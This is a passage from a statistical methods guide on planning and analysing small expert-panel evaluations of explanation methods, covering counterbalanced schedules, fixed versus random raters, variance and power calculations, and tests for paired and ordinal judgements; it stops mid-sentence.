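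Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to build sequences in which each method also follows every other method equally often. For $m$ methods, a Williams design needs $m$ sequences if $m$ is even and $2m$ if it is odd. It balances only the effect of the item immediately before. According to Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, if that effect is negligible, effects from earlier items usually are too, and designs that handle those earlier effects are too cumbersome to be practical.

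MRC CBU's *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects* gives a recipe:

1. Write the methods in a row, then write every rotation of that row.
2. Rearrange each row by taking its entries in the order 1, 2, $m$, 3, $m-1$, 4 and so on.
3. If $m$ is odd, add a reversed copy of every row.

For four methods, the second step takes the entries in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC become ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, in which each method follows each of the others exactly once. For three methods, the second step changes nothing and the third adds three reversed rows:

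| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | A | B | C |
| Sequence 2 | B | C | A |
| Sequence 3 | C | A | B |
| Sequence 4 | C | B | A |
| Sequence 5 | A | C | B |
| Sequence 6 | B | A | C |

Three methods can be shown in six possible orders. Across all six, each method appears twice in every position and immediately follows each other method twice. The R Project's *crossdes-package* (2013) can generate such designs and check their balance.

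A small distortion remains because no method follows itself within a sequence, so the best method always comes after a worse one. Suppose each rating shifts by $c$ times the quality of the previous explanation. Leaving aside the first position, the measured difference between two methods is then

$$\left(1-\frac{c}{m-1}\right)$$

times the true difference. With three methods and $c=0.03$, roughly what Mathur and colleagues found for their more reliable translation raters, the difference shrinks by 1.5%. That is too little to matter in a study with a few experts.

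Researchers with more participants can assign each person one order. *Ptolemy* (2026), a study of three interfaces for exploring data, had 12 participants and used each of the six possible orders twice. Three experts can't cover six orders this way, but each expert can work through all six if the researcher divides the documents into blocks of three and uses a different order for each block.

The researcher also has to balance which method goes with which document. *MAESTRO* (2026), which compared four versions of a chatbot interface on four tasks, needed participants in multiples of 16 for full balance. In its published schedule for the first four participants, two of the four tasks each appear with only one interface. A team that stopped after four people could not have separated the effects of those interfaces from the difficulty of the tasks.

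### Sharing 24 long documents among three experts

Suppose a researcher wants to compare three methods, one of which can be the score-only arm, with three experts and 24 documents of 10,000 tokens each. As in the earlier reading estimates, each document takes 33 minutes to read and each judgement takes one minute. Two clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) spent an average of 17 to just over 30 seconds looking at each explanation, so a minute leaves some time to answer questions.

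Each of the three experts reads every document once, and the methods rotate so that no two experts see the same document with the same method. The table divides the work into eight sittings of three documents. In the first sitting, for example, Expert 1 sees document 1 with method A, document 2 with B and document 3 with C.

| Sitting | Documents | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
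| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | A B C | B C A | C A B |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | C B A | A C B | B A C |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | B C A | C A B | A B C |
| 4 | 10, 11, 12 | A C B | B A C | C B A |
| 5 | 13, 14, 15 | C A B | A B C | B C A |
| 6 | 16, 17, 18 | B A C | C B A | A C B |
| 7 | 19, 20, 21 | A B C | B C A | C A B |
| 8 | 22, 23, 24 | C B A | A C B | B A C |

Every expert uses each method once per sitting and eight times in total, so gradual practice or fatigue affects the methods about equally. Each of the six orders appears four times in the table. A sitting takes 102 minutes, and a long break before the next one limits carry-over. Each expert should take the eight sittings in a separately shuffled order. If one expert drops out, the other two will still have judged every method equally often.

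Within a sitting, all three experts read the documents in the same order, so an unusually clear document could lower everyone's ratings of the next one. This makes the ratings of individual documents less trustworthy, but it doesn't favour any method, because each method appears once on that next document.

The weakness of this plan is that different experts judge the methods on any one document, so a difference between methods is also a difference between experts. An expert's general harshness cancels out over the 24 documents, but their knowledge of a particular subject may not. If the only cardiologist on the panel saw most of the heart records with method A, A could look better or worse than it is. Putting three similar records in each sitting prevents this, because each expert then sees one of them with each method.

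No two experts judge the same explanation under this plan, so it can't show how far they agree. To measure agreement, Jesus and colleagues had all three analysts review the same purchases for about 12.5% of each sample. The same share here would be three extra documents, one per method, which every expert would see with the same explanation. They would add 1.7 hours per expert. Jesus and colleagues suspected that their shared set was too small to measure agreement well, so three documents can reveal only large disagreements.

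In a side-by-side design, each expert reads a document once and then judges its three explanations together. Every expert judges every method on the same documents, which makes this a crossed design. The researcher can use each of the six possible screen orders for four of the 24 documents. This design takes each expert 48 minutes longer than the one-reading plan but yields three times as many judgements.

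Haygood and colleagues note that memory is not a problem in side-by-side comparisons, because people need to remember one image when judging another. But each rating depends heavily on the two explanations next to it, and differences in format are most obvious. This plan also measures only plausibility, because the expert sees all three explanations before making any decision.

In the repeat-reading plan, each expert reads every document three times, weeks apart, with a different explanation method each time. For the second reading, the researcher replaces A with B, B with C and C with A throughout the table, then does the same again for the third. Of the three plans, only this one has the same expert make a real decision about the same document with every method.

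Showing experts the same document more than once is by far the most expensive option, and nobody has established how long the gaps between viewings should be. Among the 68 radiology experiments that Haygood and colleagues considered open to memory bias, the median gap was 14 days and six experiments had none. *Technical and Diagnostic Issues in Whole Slide Imaging Published Validation Studies* reviewed 45 pathology studies, of which 13 did not report a gap and the rest used gaps of seven days to two years. The four neuroradiologists in *Bringing light to the reading room* waited more than six months. Since X-ray readers recognised many patients after a day and a half, and long records are probably more memorable, six weeks seems a sensible minimum.

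Gaps of that length make it harder to keep a panel together. The eight observers in *Observer Performance in the Use of Digital and Optical Microscopy* needed about a year for four sessions. In *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, clinicians assessed the same cases twice, six weeks apart, and 38 of the 71 who enrolled completed both rounds. A panel of three would be too small after losses on that scale. However, the first reading in this plan is identical to the one-reading plan, so a researcher can fall back on those results if an expert leaves or clearly remembers the records.

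| Plan | Hours per expert | Hours for three experts | Judgements | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 13.6 | 40.8 | 72 | Differences between experts on the same document |
| Side by side | 14.4 | 43.2 | 216 | Contrast with the other explanations on screen |
| Repeat readings | 40.8 | 122.4 | 216 | Memory of the record and changes in the expert over time |

Most small panels will do best by combining the two quicker plans. The expert reads a document with one explanation, locks in a decision, and only then compares all three explanations side by side. This takes 14.8 hours per expert and measures both utility and plausibility. However, the experts get to know every method early on, which may influence their later decisions. If decisions matter much more than ratings, the researcher can limit the side-by-side comparison to the last few sittings.

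### Repeated items and a saved random seed

A few repeated items show how consistent each expert is. If an expert gives the same explanation a four one week and a two the next, a two-point disagreement with a colleague means little. The translation ratings that Mathur and colleagues analysed included ten repeats in every 100 items. Each repeat has to use the same method and display as the original, or a different rating could come from a change in the explanation rather than the expert's inconsistency.

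Repeating three whole documents, one per method, would add another 1.7 hours per expert. Repeating 15 single highlights, each shown in its paragraph, takes about 25 minutes. The researcher should not announce the repeats and should place them as far as possible from the originals. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, the 39 readers saw the same images again at least a month later, in a new order. Experts who remember their earlier answer may give it again, so the measured consistency is probably an upper limit.

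A random seed is the number from which a program generates its shuffles. With the same program and seed, anyone can reproduce the schedule. Before the first session, the program should number the documents, assign the labels A, B and C to the methods and Expert 1, 2 and 3 to the people, shuffle the sittings and pick the repeats. Fixing the schedule this early prevents anyone from changing it after seeing early results. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, fixed its allocation before collecting any responses. The key holder should keep the seed secret until the experts have locked their answers, because anyone with the program and the seed can work out which method produced each explanation.

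## How much a few experts can show

A balanced schedule makes the comparison between methods fair, but how certain the conclusion is depends on whom it covers. A hospital with three coders may only want to know which explanation method helps those three. A researcher who publishes the same study usually wants to claim that the method helps coders in general. That claim is much less certain, even with the same ratings, because the three coders may be unusual.

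### These experts, or experts like them

Statisticians treat the experts as fixed if a claim covers only the people in the study, and as random if it extends to a larger group they represent. Documents can be treated as fixed or random in the same way.

Psychologists learned the importance of this choice from experiments with words. They averaged each participant's responses over a list of words, tested the averages, and drew a conclusion about words in general, although another list might have given a different result. According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and a 1973 paper by Herb Clark made it widely known. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that ignored the variation between words, or between participants, gave false positives at least ten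 times as often as intended.

Most psychology experiments have many participants and few words. A study with three experts and hundreds of highlights has the reverse, so the danger is ignoring the variation between experts. *The generalizability crisis* argues that a statistical model should treat as random everything the researcher wants to generalise over, which few psychologists do for anything except participants. The hospital with three coders can still treat them as fixed, because it makes no claim about anyone else.

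Radiologists have worked with small expert panels for decades. In multi-reader multi-case studies, several radiologists (the readers) interpret scans from many patients (the cases). *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software for planning such studies. Users specify whether to treat the readers, the cases or both as random. The paper's example uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. The measure of accuracy was the probability that a radiologist gives a scan with a tear a higher suspicion score than a scan without one. The goal was an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the two kinds of scan on this measure.

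| Claim covers | Cases needed with five readers |
|---|---|
| These readers, other cases | 126 |
| Other readers, these kinds of case only as sampled | 166 |
| Other readers and other cases | 213 |

With three readers, even 2,000 cases are not enough for the most general claim. With six readers, it needs 170 cases, and with eight, 134. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for claims about readers in general, and treating smaller panels as fixed. But Obuchowski (2000) calculated sample sizes for similar studies and found that four observers are usually too few when observers vary a lot. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore that cites the advice of Hillis and Schartz, used 17 readers.

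Treating observers as fixed or random can change a study's conclusions. Svalkvist, Fagman and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of deep-learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, had five observers rate scans of 25 patients, with three ways of turning the scanner's data into images. They calculated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from their data. They kept all five observers in every sample to treat them as fixed, and redrew the observers as well to treat them as random. Three differences were significant with fixed observers but not with random ones, although most of the other significant differences remained. The team reported the fixed analysis as its main result because it had so few observers. Redrawing from only five people also tends to understate how much observers vary, so the random analysis probably still understated the uncertainty.

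No calculation can make an unrepresentative panel representative. If all three coders come from the hospital that developed the method, treating them as a random sample of coders widens the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose $E$ experts rate the same $D$ documents with both method A and method B. The rating that expert $e$ gives document $d$ with method $k$ is a sum of several parts:

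$$Y_{edk}=\mu_k+a_e+b_d+c_{ed}+u_{ek}+v_{dk}+r_{edk}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the method's true average. The next three terms are the same for every method. They are the expert's general leniency $a_e$, the document's general effect on ratings $b_d$, and any special reaction this expert has to this document, $c_{ed}$. The last three terms vary by method. They are the expert's particular liking for the method $u_{ek}$, how well the method suits the document $v_{dk}$, and everything left over, including inconsistency, $r_{edk}$.

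When the researcher subtracts an expert's rating of B from the same expert's rating of A on the same document, the parts $a_e$, $b_d$ and $c_{ed}$ cancel. Each of the other three appears once for A and once for B, which doubles its variance. Averaging then divides the expert-by-method variance $\sigma_u^2$ by the number of experts, the document-by-method variance $\sigma_v^2$ by the number of documents, and the residual variance $\sigma_r^2$ by the number of expert-document pairs:

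$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B)=2\left(\frac{\sigma_u^2}{E}+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{ED}\right).$$

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give equivalent formulas for this and many other designs, along with an online calculator. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ half as large as those in the formula above for the same data. Anyone entering variances from that formula into the calculator has to halve these two first.

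This example uses a five-point scale and invented variances of $\sigma_u^2=0.10$, $\sigma_v^2=0.20$ and $\sigma_r^2=0.60$. The expert-by-method variance, 0.10, is half the variance of the experts' true differences between methods, as Hillis and Schartz note for their own model. Those differences therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.20}$, or 0.45 points. If experts prefer A by half a point on average, about 95% of them have a true preference between 0.4 points for B and 1.4 points for A, and about one in eight really prefers B.

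With three experts and 24 documents, the variance of the difference is

$$2\left(\frac{0.10}{3}+\frac{0.20}{24}+\frac{0.60}{72}\right)=0.10,$$

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.32 points. If the claim covers only these experts, the expert-by-method part drops out and the standard error is smaller.

| Experts | Documents | Standard error, experts in general | Standard error, these experts only |
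|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 240 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Using ten times as many documents makes the result for these three experts about three times as precise, but barely improves the precision of the estimate for experts in general. With three experts, the standard error of that estimate can never fall below $\sqrt{2\times0.10/3}=0.26$, however many documents they read. Adding seven experts reduces it more than adding 216 documents.

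Judd and colleagues show that statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference, has the same limit. With only a few participants, adding more items for them to judge usually can't raise power to 100%, and neither can adding participants when there are only a few items. When participants and items vary about equally, they recommend adding to whichever sample is smaller.

Experts can also each read a different set of documents. Judd and colleagues report that this always gives more power for the same number of judgements per person, because the study covers more documents. If each of ten experts judged both methods on 24 documents of their own, the standard error would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. With three experts it would only fall from 0.32 to 0.30, because the experts themselves cause most of the uncertainty. The researcher would also be unable to measure agreement between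 experts and would need correct answers for three times as many documents, so there is little reason to do this with a panel of three.

### When an expert sees each document with only one method

With the previous section's one-reading plan for three experts and 24 documents, the researcher can no longer subtract two ratings by the same expert of the same document, so the special reactions $c_{ed}$ don't cancel. Each method also gets 24 judgements instead of 72. The variance of the difference between two methods becomes

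$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_u^2}{3}+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{24}+\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_r^2}{24}\right).$$

The experts' leniency and the documents' general effects still cancel, but only because the plan is balanced.

The added variance $\sigma_c^2$ can be large. Judd and colleagues describe an experiment in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Personal tastes for particular faces accounted for 33% of the variance, differences in raters' leniency for 15%, and differences between faces for 26%. Experts reading medical records may disagree less than people judging faces, but a cardiologist and a general physician could easily react differently to the same heart record.

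If $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.30, the standard error of the one-reading plan is 0.40. Having every expert read every document three times would lower it to 0.32 but triple the hours. The one-reading plan therefore makes better use of the experts' time than one might expect from its small number of judgements.

### What two to ten experts can establish about others

The simplest way to generalise to experts outside the study is to calculate each expert's average difference between the methods and analyse only those averages, so a study with three experts has only three data points.

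A sign test counts how many experts lean towards each method. If experts in general were equally likely to lean either way, all three would favour A with probability 1/8 and all three would favour B with probability 1/8. The two-sided p-value for complete agreement is therefore 0.25. In general, it is

$$p_{\min}=2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^E.$$

A two-sided sign test needs at least six experts to get a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, because five experts who all prefer the same method only bring it down to 0.0625. With six experts, a single dissenter raises the p-value to 0.22.

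A t-test also uses the size of each expert's average difference. It divides the panel's overall difference by a standard error estimated from how much the average differences vary between experts. A few experts give a poor estimate of that variation, so the threshold for significance is higher.

The table assumes 24 documents and the variances from the example, so the standard deviation of the experts' average differences is 0.5 points. The last two columns show the overall difference needed for significance when the experts vary by this typical amount, and the chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

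| Experts | Sign test, lowest p | t threshold | Difference needed | Chance of detecting 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 12.7 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 2.8 | 0.62 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 2.6 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.3 | 0.36 | 80% |

Two experts with a typical spread between them can't reach significance on a five-point scale, because the two methods' average ratings would have to differ by more than four points, the most the scale allows. Two experts can reach significance if their average differences between the methods are nearly identical, such as 0.50 and 0.55 points, but a researcher can't plan on that. With three experts, increasing the number of documents from 24 to 240 only lowers the difference needed for significance from 1.2 to 1.1 points.

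These tests treat the documents as fixed. All the experts read the same 24 records, so if those records happen to suit method A, every expert's average shifts in the same direction and the spread between experts doesn't reveal it. A claim that also covers other documents needs a statistical model that includes variation between documents as well as between experts.

A non-significant result from three experts is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. If the panel prefers A by half a point and the experts vary by the typical amount, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.7, which includes both a clear advantage for B and a very large one for A. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the interval instead of only whether the test was significant, and this matters even more with a small panel.

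### Small p-values for these particular experts

A study with very few experts can still produce a small, valid p-value if its claim covers only those experts and those documents. The p-value then comes from the random assignment of methods to documents, not from a comparison between experts.

Suppose one expert rates eight documents, and a program picks four at random to show with method A and shows the other four with method B. If the method makes no difference to this expert, every document would have received the same rating with the other method. There are 70 ways to choose four documents out of eight. If the four documents shown with A received the four highest ratings, only that choice and the reverse, with those four shown with B, give such a large difference, so the two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With 24 documents, 12 per method, there are 2,704,156 choices, and the p-value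 can be less than one in a million.

A larger study works the same way. The researcher keeps the ratings as they are, uses the scheduling program to generate perhaps 10,000 other schedules, and recalculates the difference between methods for each one. The p-value is the share of all the schedules, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the observed difference. The new schedules must follow the original rules, so if the program gave every expert each method once per sitting, they must do so too.

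In side-by-side comparisons, the two explanations are randomly assigned to sides. The researcher can therefore test whether an expert would have picked the same side if the explanations had been swapped.

A small p-value from this test shows that the method affected at least one expert's ratings, but not necessarily everyone's. If one of three experts rates A 1.5 points higher and the other two see no difference, the panel's average favours A by half a point, which may well be significant. The researcher should therefore report each expert's result separately, which takes only a few lines for a panel this small.

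### Several judgements from one document

Asking for several judgements per document makes better use of reading time, but those judgements tend to be similar, because an unusually clear record may make every highlight look good. Lindquist made a related complaint about education research in 1940, according to the James Lind Library's *The impact of EF Lindquist's 1940 text Statistical Analysis in Educational Research*. He said that researchers with test scores from large numbers of students thought small-sample statistics didn't concern them, even though most of their samples were not simple random samples.

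The design effect measures how much this similarity costs. If an expert makes $m$ judgements about each document and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements about the same document, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent judgements by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of judgements by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information. The earlier estimate for six hours of work was nine long documents with six judgements each, or 54 in all. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1+5\times0.3=2.5$ and the effective sample size is about 22. With a correlation of 0.1 it is 36, and with 0.5 it is 15. All three are larger than the ten judgements the expert could make in the same time by making only one per document.

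The benefit of more judgements per document soon runs out, because $D$ documents can never be worth more than $D/\rho$ independent judgements. For nine documents and a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 30. If reading a document takes $r$ minutes and each judgement takes $j$ minutes, the most efficient number of judgements per document is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{r}{j}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If reading takes 33 minutes, each judgement takes one minute and the correlation is 0.3, the best number of judgements is about nine. Six is practically as good and less tiring.

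When an expert judges both methods on the same documents, a document's general effect on ratings cancels, so the similarity that remains comes from the method suiting some documents better than others. For a single expert, the relevant correlation is then

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_r^2},$$

which is 0.25 with the variances used above. It is often lower than the correlation between the raw ratings, so a design effect calculated from raw ratings may be too pessimistic for a comparison of methods.

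Judgements by the same expert are correlated too. In the example with three experts and 24 documents, each method receives 72 judgements, but the standard error of 0.32 is the same as it would be with 18 independent judgements per method, each by a different expert on a different document. If the same three experts judge 240 documents, each method receives 720 judgements, equivalent to only about 26 independent ones. Ten experts judging 24 documents produce 240 judgements per method, equivalent to 43. A researcher who analysed the 720 judgements as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.26, and would find many differences that another panel would not confirm.

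### Planning by simulation

Formulas like these assume a complete, balanced design and a simple measurement scale. Real studies have missing ratings, unequal numbers of highlights and experts who rarely use the ends of the scale. A simulation can include all of these. The statistician Andrew Gelman tells students and colleagues never to collect data before doing a simulation study (reply printed with Lakens, 2025, in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*).

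A simulation for a small panel takes five steps:

1. Run a pilot in which a few experts judge several documents with each method, and estimate the variances.
2. Choose the smallest difference that would change the decision, such as half a point or five more correct codes per hundred.
3. Have a program generate ratings for the planned experts, documents and schedule. It draws a random value for each part of the rating, adds the chosen difference and rounds the result to the scale.
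4. Analyse the invented ratings exactly as planned for the real ones, and record the estimate, its confidence interval and the p-value.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps several thousand times, then do the same with a true difference of zero.

The runs with a real difference show how often the study would detect it and how wide the intervals would be. We can also check how often the analysis finds a difference in the runs that have none. If that happens in 15% of those runs instead of 5%, the analysis probably doesn't account for some of the variation between experts or documents.

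The researcher should use the pilot to estimate the variances, not the difference between methods. Gelman and Carlin warn in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) that differences from preliminary data are likely to mislead, because the samples are small and researchers tend to follow up the results that look interesting. A study planned around an exaggerated difference will be too small.

Even the variances are uncertain, especially the expert-by-method variance. If a pilot with three experts estimates it at 0.10, the usual 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.03 to nearly 4, the largest variance possible on a five-point scale. With five experts, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.8. Researchers should therefore run the simulation with several values of this variance. In the example with three experts and 24 documents, the standard error is 0.23 if the variance is 0.03 and 0.48 if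 it is 0.30. Earlier studies with more experts can narrow the range if the task was similar.

Planning often takes several rounds. Hillis and Schartz suggest starting with the smallest difference that matters, calculating the readers and cases required, then checking whether the study is affordable. If it isn't, the researcher has to accept less power or aim to detect only a larger difference. With a small panel, the researcher can also limit the claim to the experts who take part. It is better to decide this while planning than after seeing which analysis gives a significant result.

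### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

A study with low statistical power will usually miss a real difference. When it does find one, it tends to overstate the difference, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance.

If the true difference is 0.32 points and the standard error is also 0.32, the study has 17% power, according to Gelman and Carlin's calculation for a true effect of one standard error. With the usual threshold of about two standard errors, only estimates above 0.62 are significant in the right direction, so even the smallest of these is nearly double the true difference. On average, significant estimates exaggerate the size of the difference by a factor of about 2.5.

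Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error, and they call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. A significant result in the wrong direction is a Type S (sign) error. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and Type S errors become common below about 10%.

One of their examples is a study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference was well below one point. Even if the real difference had been a full point, a statistically significant result from this study would have had a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction and would have overstated the difference about eightfold. The sample was large for a psychology study but far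 too small to measure such a small effect reliably.

With three experts, the high t threshold limits the exaggeration somewhat, because a result can also reach significance when the experts happen to agree closely. In the example with 24 documents, 18% of studies would detect a true difference of 0.5 points, and those studies would report an average difference of about 0.73 points.

Lakens disputes the value of these concepts, arguing that Type S errors are conceptually incoherent and that the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant, is a simpler way to learn about exaggeration. Gelman replies that the calculations are useful and that some design analysis should precede almost any study. Their disagreement matters little in practice here, since both accept that selecting significant results inflates estimates. The "difference needed" in the earlier table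 is a critical effect size, and a researcher who sees that a study with three experts needs a difference of 1.2 points will already know to distrust a significant result.

The exaggeration comes from reporting a result only when it is significant. Researchers can avoid adding to it by committing in advance to publish the estimate and its interval, whatever they are. A hospital choosing between methods should be wary of a small study that reports only the significant comparison.

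### The case for few participants and many measurements

Some researchers think small panels can provide good evidence. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) argue that when a researcher measures each person precisely enough to test the effect in that person alone, every participant is a separate replication of the experiment. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered how memories fade by testing only himself. Smith and Little also point out that vision scientists often publish results from two or three observers, and that these results have held up well.

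They support this with a simulation of response times. Each simulated participant completed 400 trials in each of four conditions, and only some participants had the effect being tested. With four participants, tests on each person detected the effect in more than 90% of those who had it. A conventional test of the group average did about as well only when all four had the effect. If even one did not, its power fell to about 30%. The group average also did not show that participants differed.

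Analysing each expert's results separately can show differences that an average would hide. If two coders work better with highlights and a third works worse, a hospital should know that before giving highlights to everyone.

The argument requires many measurements per person, which are hard to get with long documents. With the variances used above, if one expert judges both methods on 24 documents, the standard error is 0.26, and the study has slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true half-point preference. With 400 documents, the standard error would be 0.06, but reading them would take 220 hours. With short snippets, each expert can feasibly make hundreds of judgements, but the task is less realistic.

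It also works best when people differ little. Smith and Little quote the vision scientist John Ross, who attributes his field's success with small samples partly to precise measures and small differences between observers. Small differences mean a small $\sigma_u^2$ in the variance formula. If the expert-by-method variance were 0.01 instead of 0.10, three experts and 24 documents would give a standard error of 0.20, and 240 documents would halve it. Experts may differ this little when finding a planted error in a record. They probably differ more when rating how convincing a highlight looks, since the rating depends partly on taste.

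Smith and Little themselves recommend more participants when the goal is to estimate something about a population, when measuring people changes their behaviour, or when each person can provide only limited data. All three can apply to a study of explanations. For example, seeing one explanation may change how an expert makes later decisions.

Counting replications does support a rough claim about other experts. In Smith and Little's example, a researcher who finds an effect in 10 of 12 participants can reasonably call it fairly replicable. If the 12 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people with the effect would be 52% to 98%. For three out of three randomly sampled experts, it would be 29% to 100%. Three clear and consistent individual results are strong evidence that a method can help experts, but it might still help fewer than half of those who would use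 it.

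## Analysing the judgements and measuring agreement

Reasonable analyses of the same ratings can give different answers, especially when only a few experts took part. The researcher should therefore write and date the analysis plan before the key holder reveals which method is which.

### Decisions to make before revealing the key

The plan should name one primary outcome, such as the share of correct codes, and one main comparison, such as method A against the score only. It should also state whether the claim covers only these experts or experts in general. The researcher should label any other analysis as secondary.

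The researcher next decides which judgements to exclude. Feng and colleagues removed implausibly fast ratings but kept the completed comparisons from physicians who stopped partway. When documents are long, the researcher can use times from the pilot to set a minimum. The plan should also cover what to do if an expert drops out or recognises a record.

The analysis also needs a rule for ties. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence led GPT-5.5 on accuracy by 30 points with ties included in the total. Without ties, it won 75% of the comparisons and lost 25%, a lead of 50 points. The definition of a win matters as much. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead over all three competitors was 24.7 points when "somewhat better" counted as a win, but 9.6 points when only "much better" did.

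The significance threshold is easy to overlook. Jesus and colleagues used 10% instead of the usual 5%, and so reported that showing fraud analysts the model's score significantly reduced their accuracy ($p = 0.08$). This was legitimate because the researchers had chosen 10% in advance, but many readers would have called the same result non-significant.

A study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance. Jesus and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest of $m$ p-values by $m$, the next smallest by $m-1$ and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. P-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040 become 0.036, 0.060 and 0.060, so only the first stays below 0.05. In their primary analysis, Feng and colleagues tested four systems on five qualities, a total of 20 tests, without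 a correction. OpenEvidence's leads would have remained significant after one, but Claude's deficit on verifiability, with an interval from −16.6 to −0.6, would not.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) can help with the rest of the plan. It is a standard questionnaire for recording how people evaluated the output of language systems. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of it before the study starts.

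### Each expert's result before the average

The first result to report is how much each expert preferred one method to the other. Suppose three experts rate methods A and B on the same 24 documents, using a five-point scale. The invented ratings have the document-by-method variance (0.20) and residual variance (0.60) from the previous section.

| | Average preference for A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
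| Expert 1 | 0.90 points | 0.37 to 1.43 |
| Expert 2 | 0.55 points | 0.02 to 1.08 |
| Expert 3 | 0.05 points | −0.48 to 0.58 |

The average preference is half a point, but only Expert 2's preference is close to that. The experts differ by more than the noise in their ratings would usually produce ($p = 0.03$). Before calculating anything else, the researcher should look at what Expert 3 does differently. Perhaps this expert works in another specialty, or gave almost every explanation a three.

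### Yes-or-no judgements

Suppose an expert judges whether the highlights from methods A and B each support the diagnosis, using the same documents for both. McNemar's test uses only the documents where the two answers differ, because the others don't show which method is better. Let $b$ be the number of documents where only A gets a yes, and $c$ the number where only B does. If the methods are equally good, each of these documents is as likely to favour A as B.

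Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities and is the traditional choice for small samples. The asymptotic version compares $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ with a normal distribution. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact two-sided p-value. When $b \neq c$,

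$$p_{\text{mid}} = 2\sum_{x=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{x}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}-\binom{b+c}{b}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed overreactive airways, one recovered and 13 stayed the same. The exact p-value is 0.070, the asymptotic p-value is 0.034 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

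Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the exact test's false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, below the 5% target. This conservatism reduces its statistical power. The asymptotic test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by much, and the mid-p test's rate never did. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against the exact test. The choice matters for a study with 24 long documents, because the methods may get different answers on only a handful. If five documents all favour method A, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.063 and the mid-p test gives 0.031.

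The researcher should run the test separately for each expert, because pooling three experts' answers would count the same document three times. In the plan where each expert reads each document only once, no expert has pairs to compare, so the randomisation test from the previous section is a better choice.

### Ratings

Ratings on a five-point scale are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal. Averaging assumes they are, and this assumption can decide which method wins. Suppose method A always gets a three, while method B gets a two half the time and a five the other half. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if the experts consider a five only slightly better than a three, worth perhaps 3.4 points, B's average is 2.7 and A wins.

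According to Syiem and Velloso's *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), treating such ratings as evenly spaced can produce false positives, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. They reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Of 309 comparisons between pairs of conditions, 84 used t-tests, which assume equal steps between ratings, and another 61 used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Many researchers choose the Wilcoxon test to avoid that assumption, but it subtracts one rating from the other before ranking the differences, so it also treats a step from one to two like a step from four to five.

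Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which only ten analyses in their sample used. These models assume that an expert has an opinion on a continuous scale and gives a higher rating whenever it passes the next cut-off. The model estimates the cut-offs $\theta_k$ from the data, so they can be unevenly spaced:

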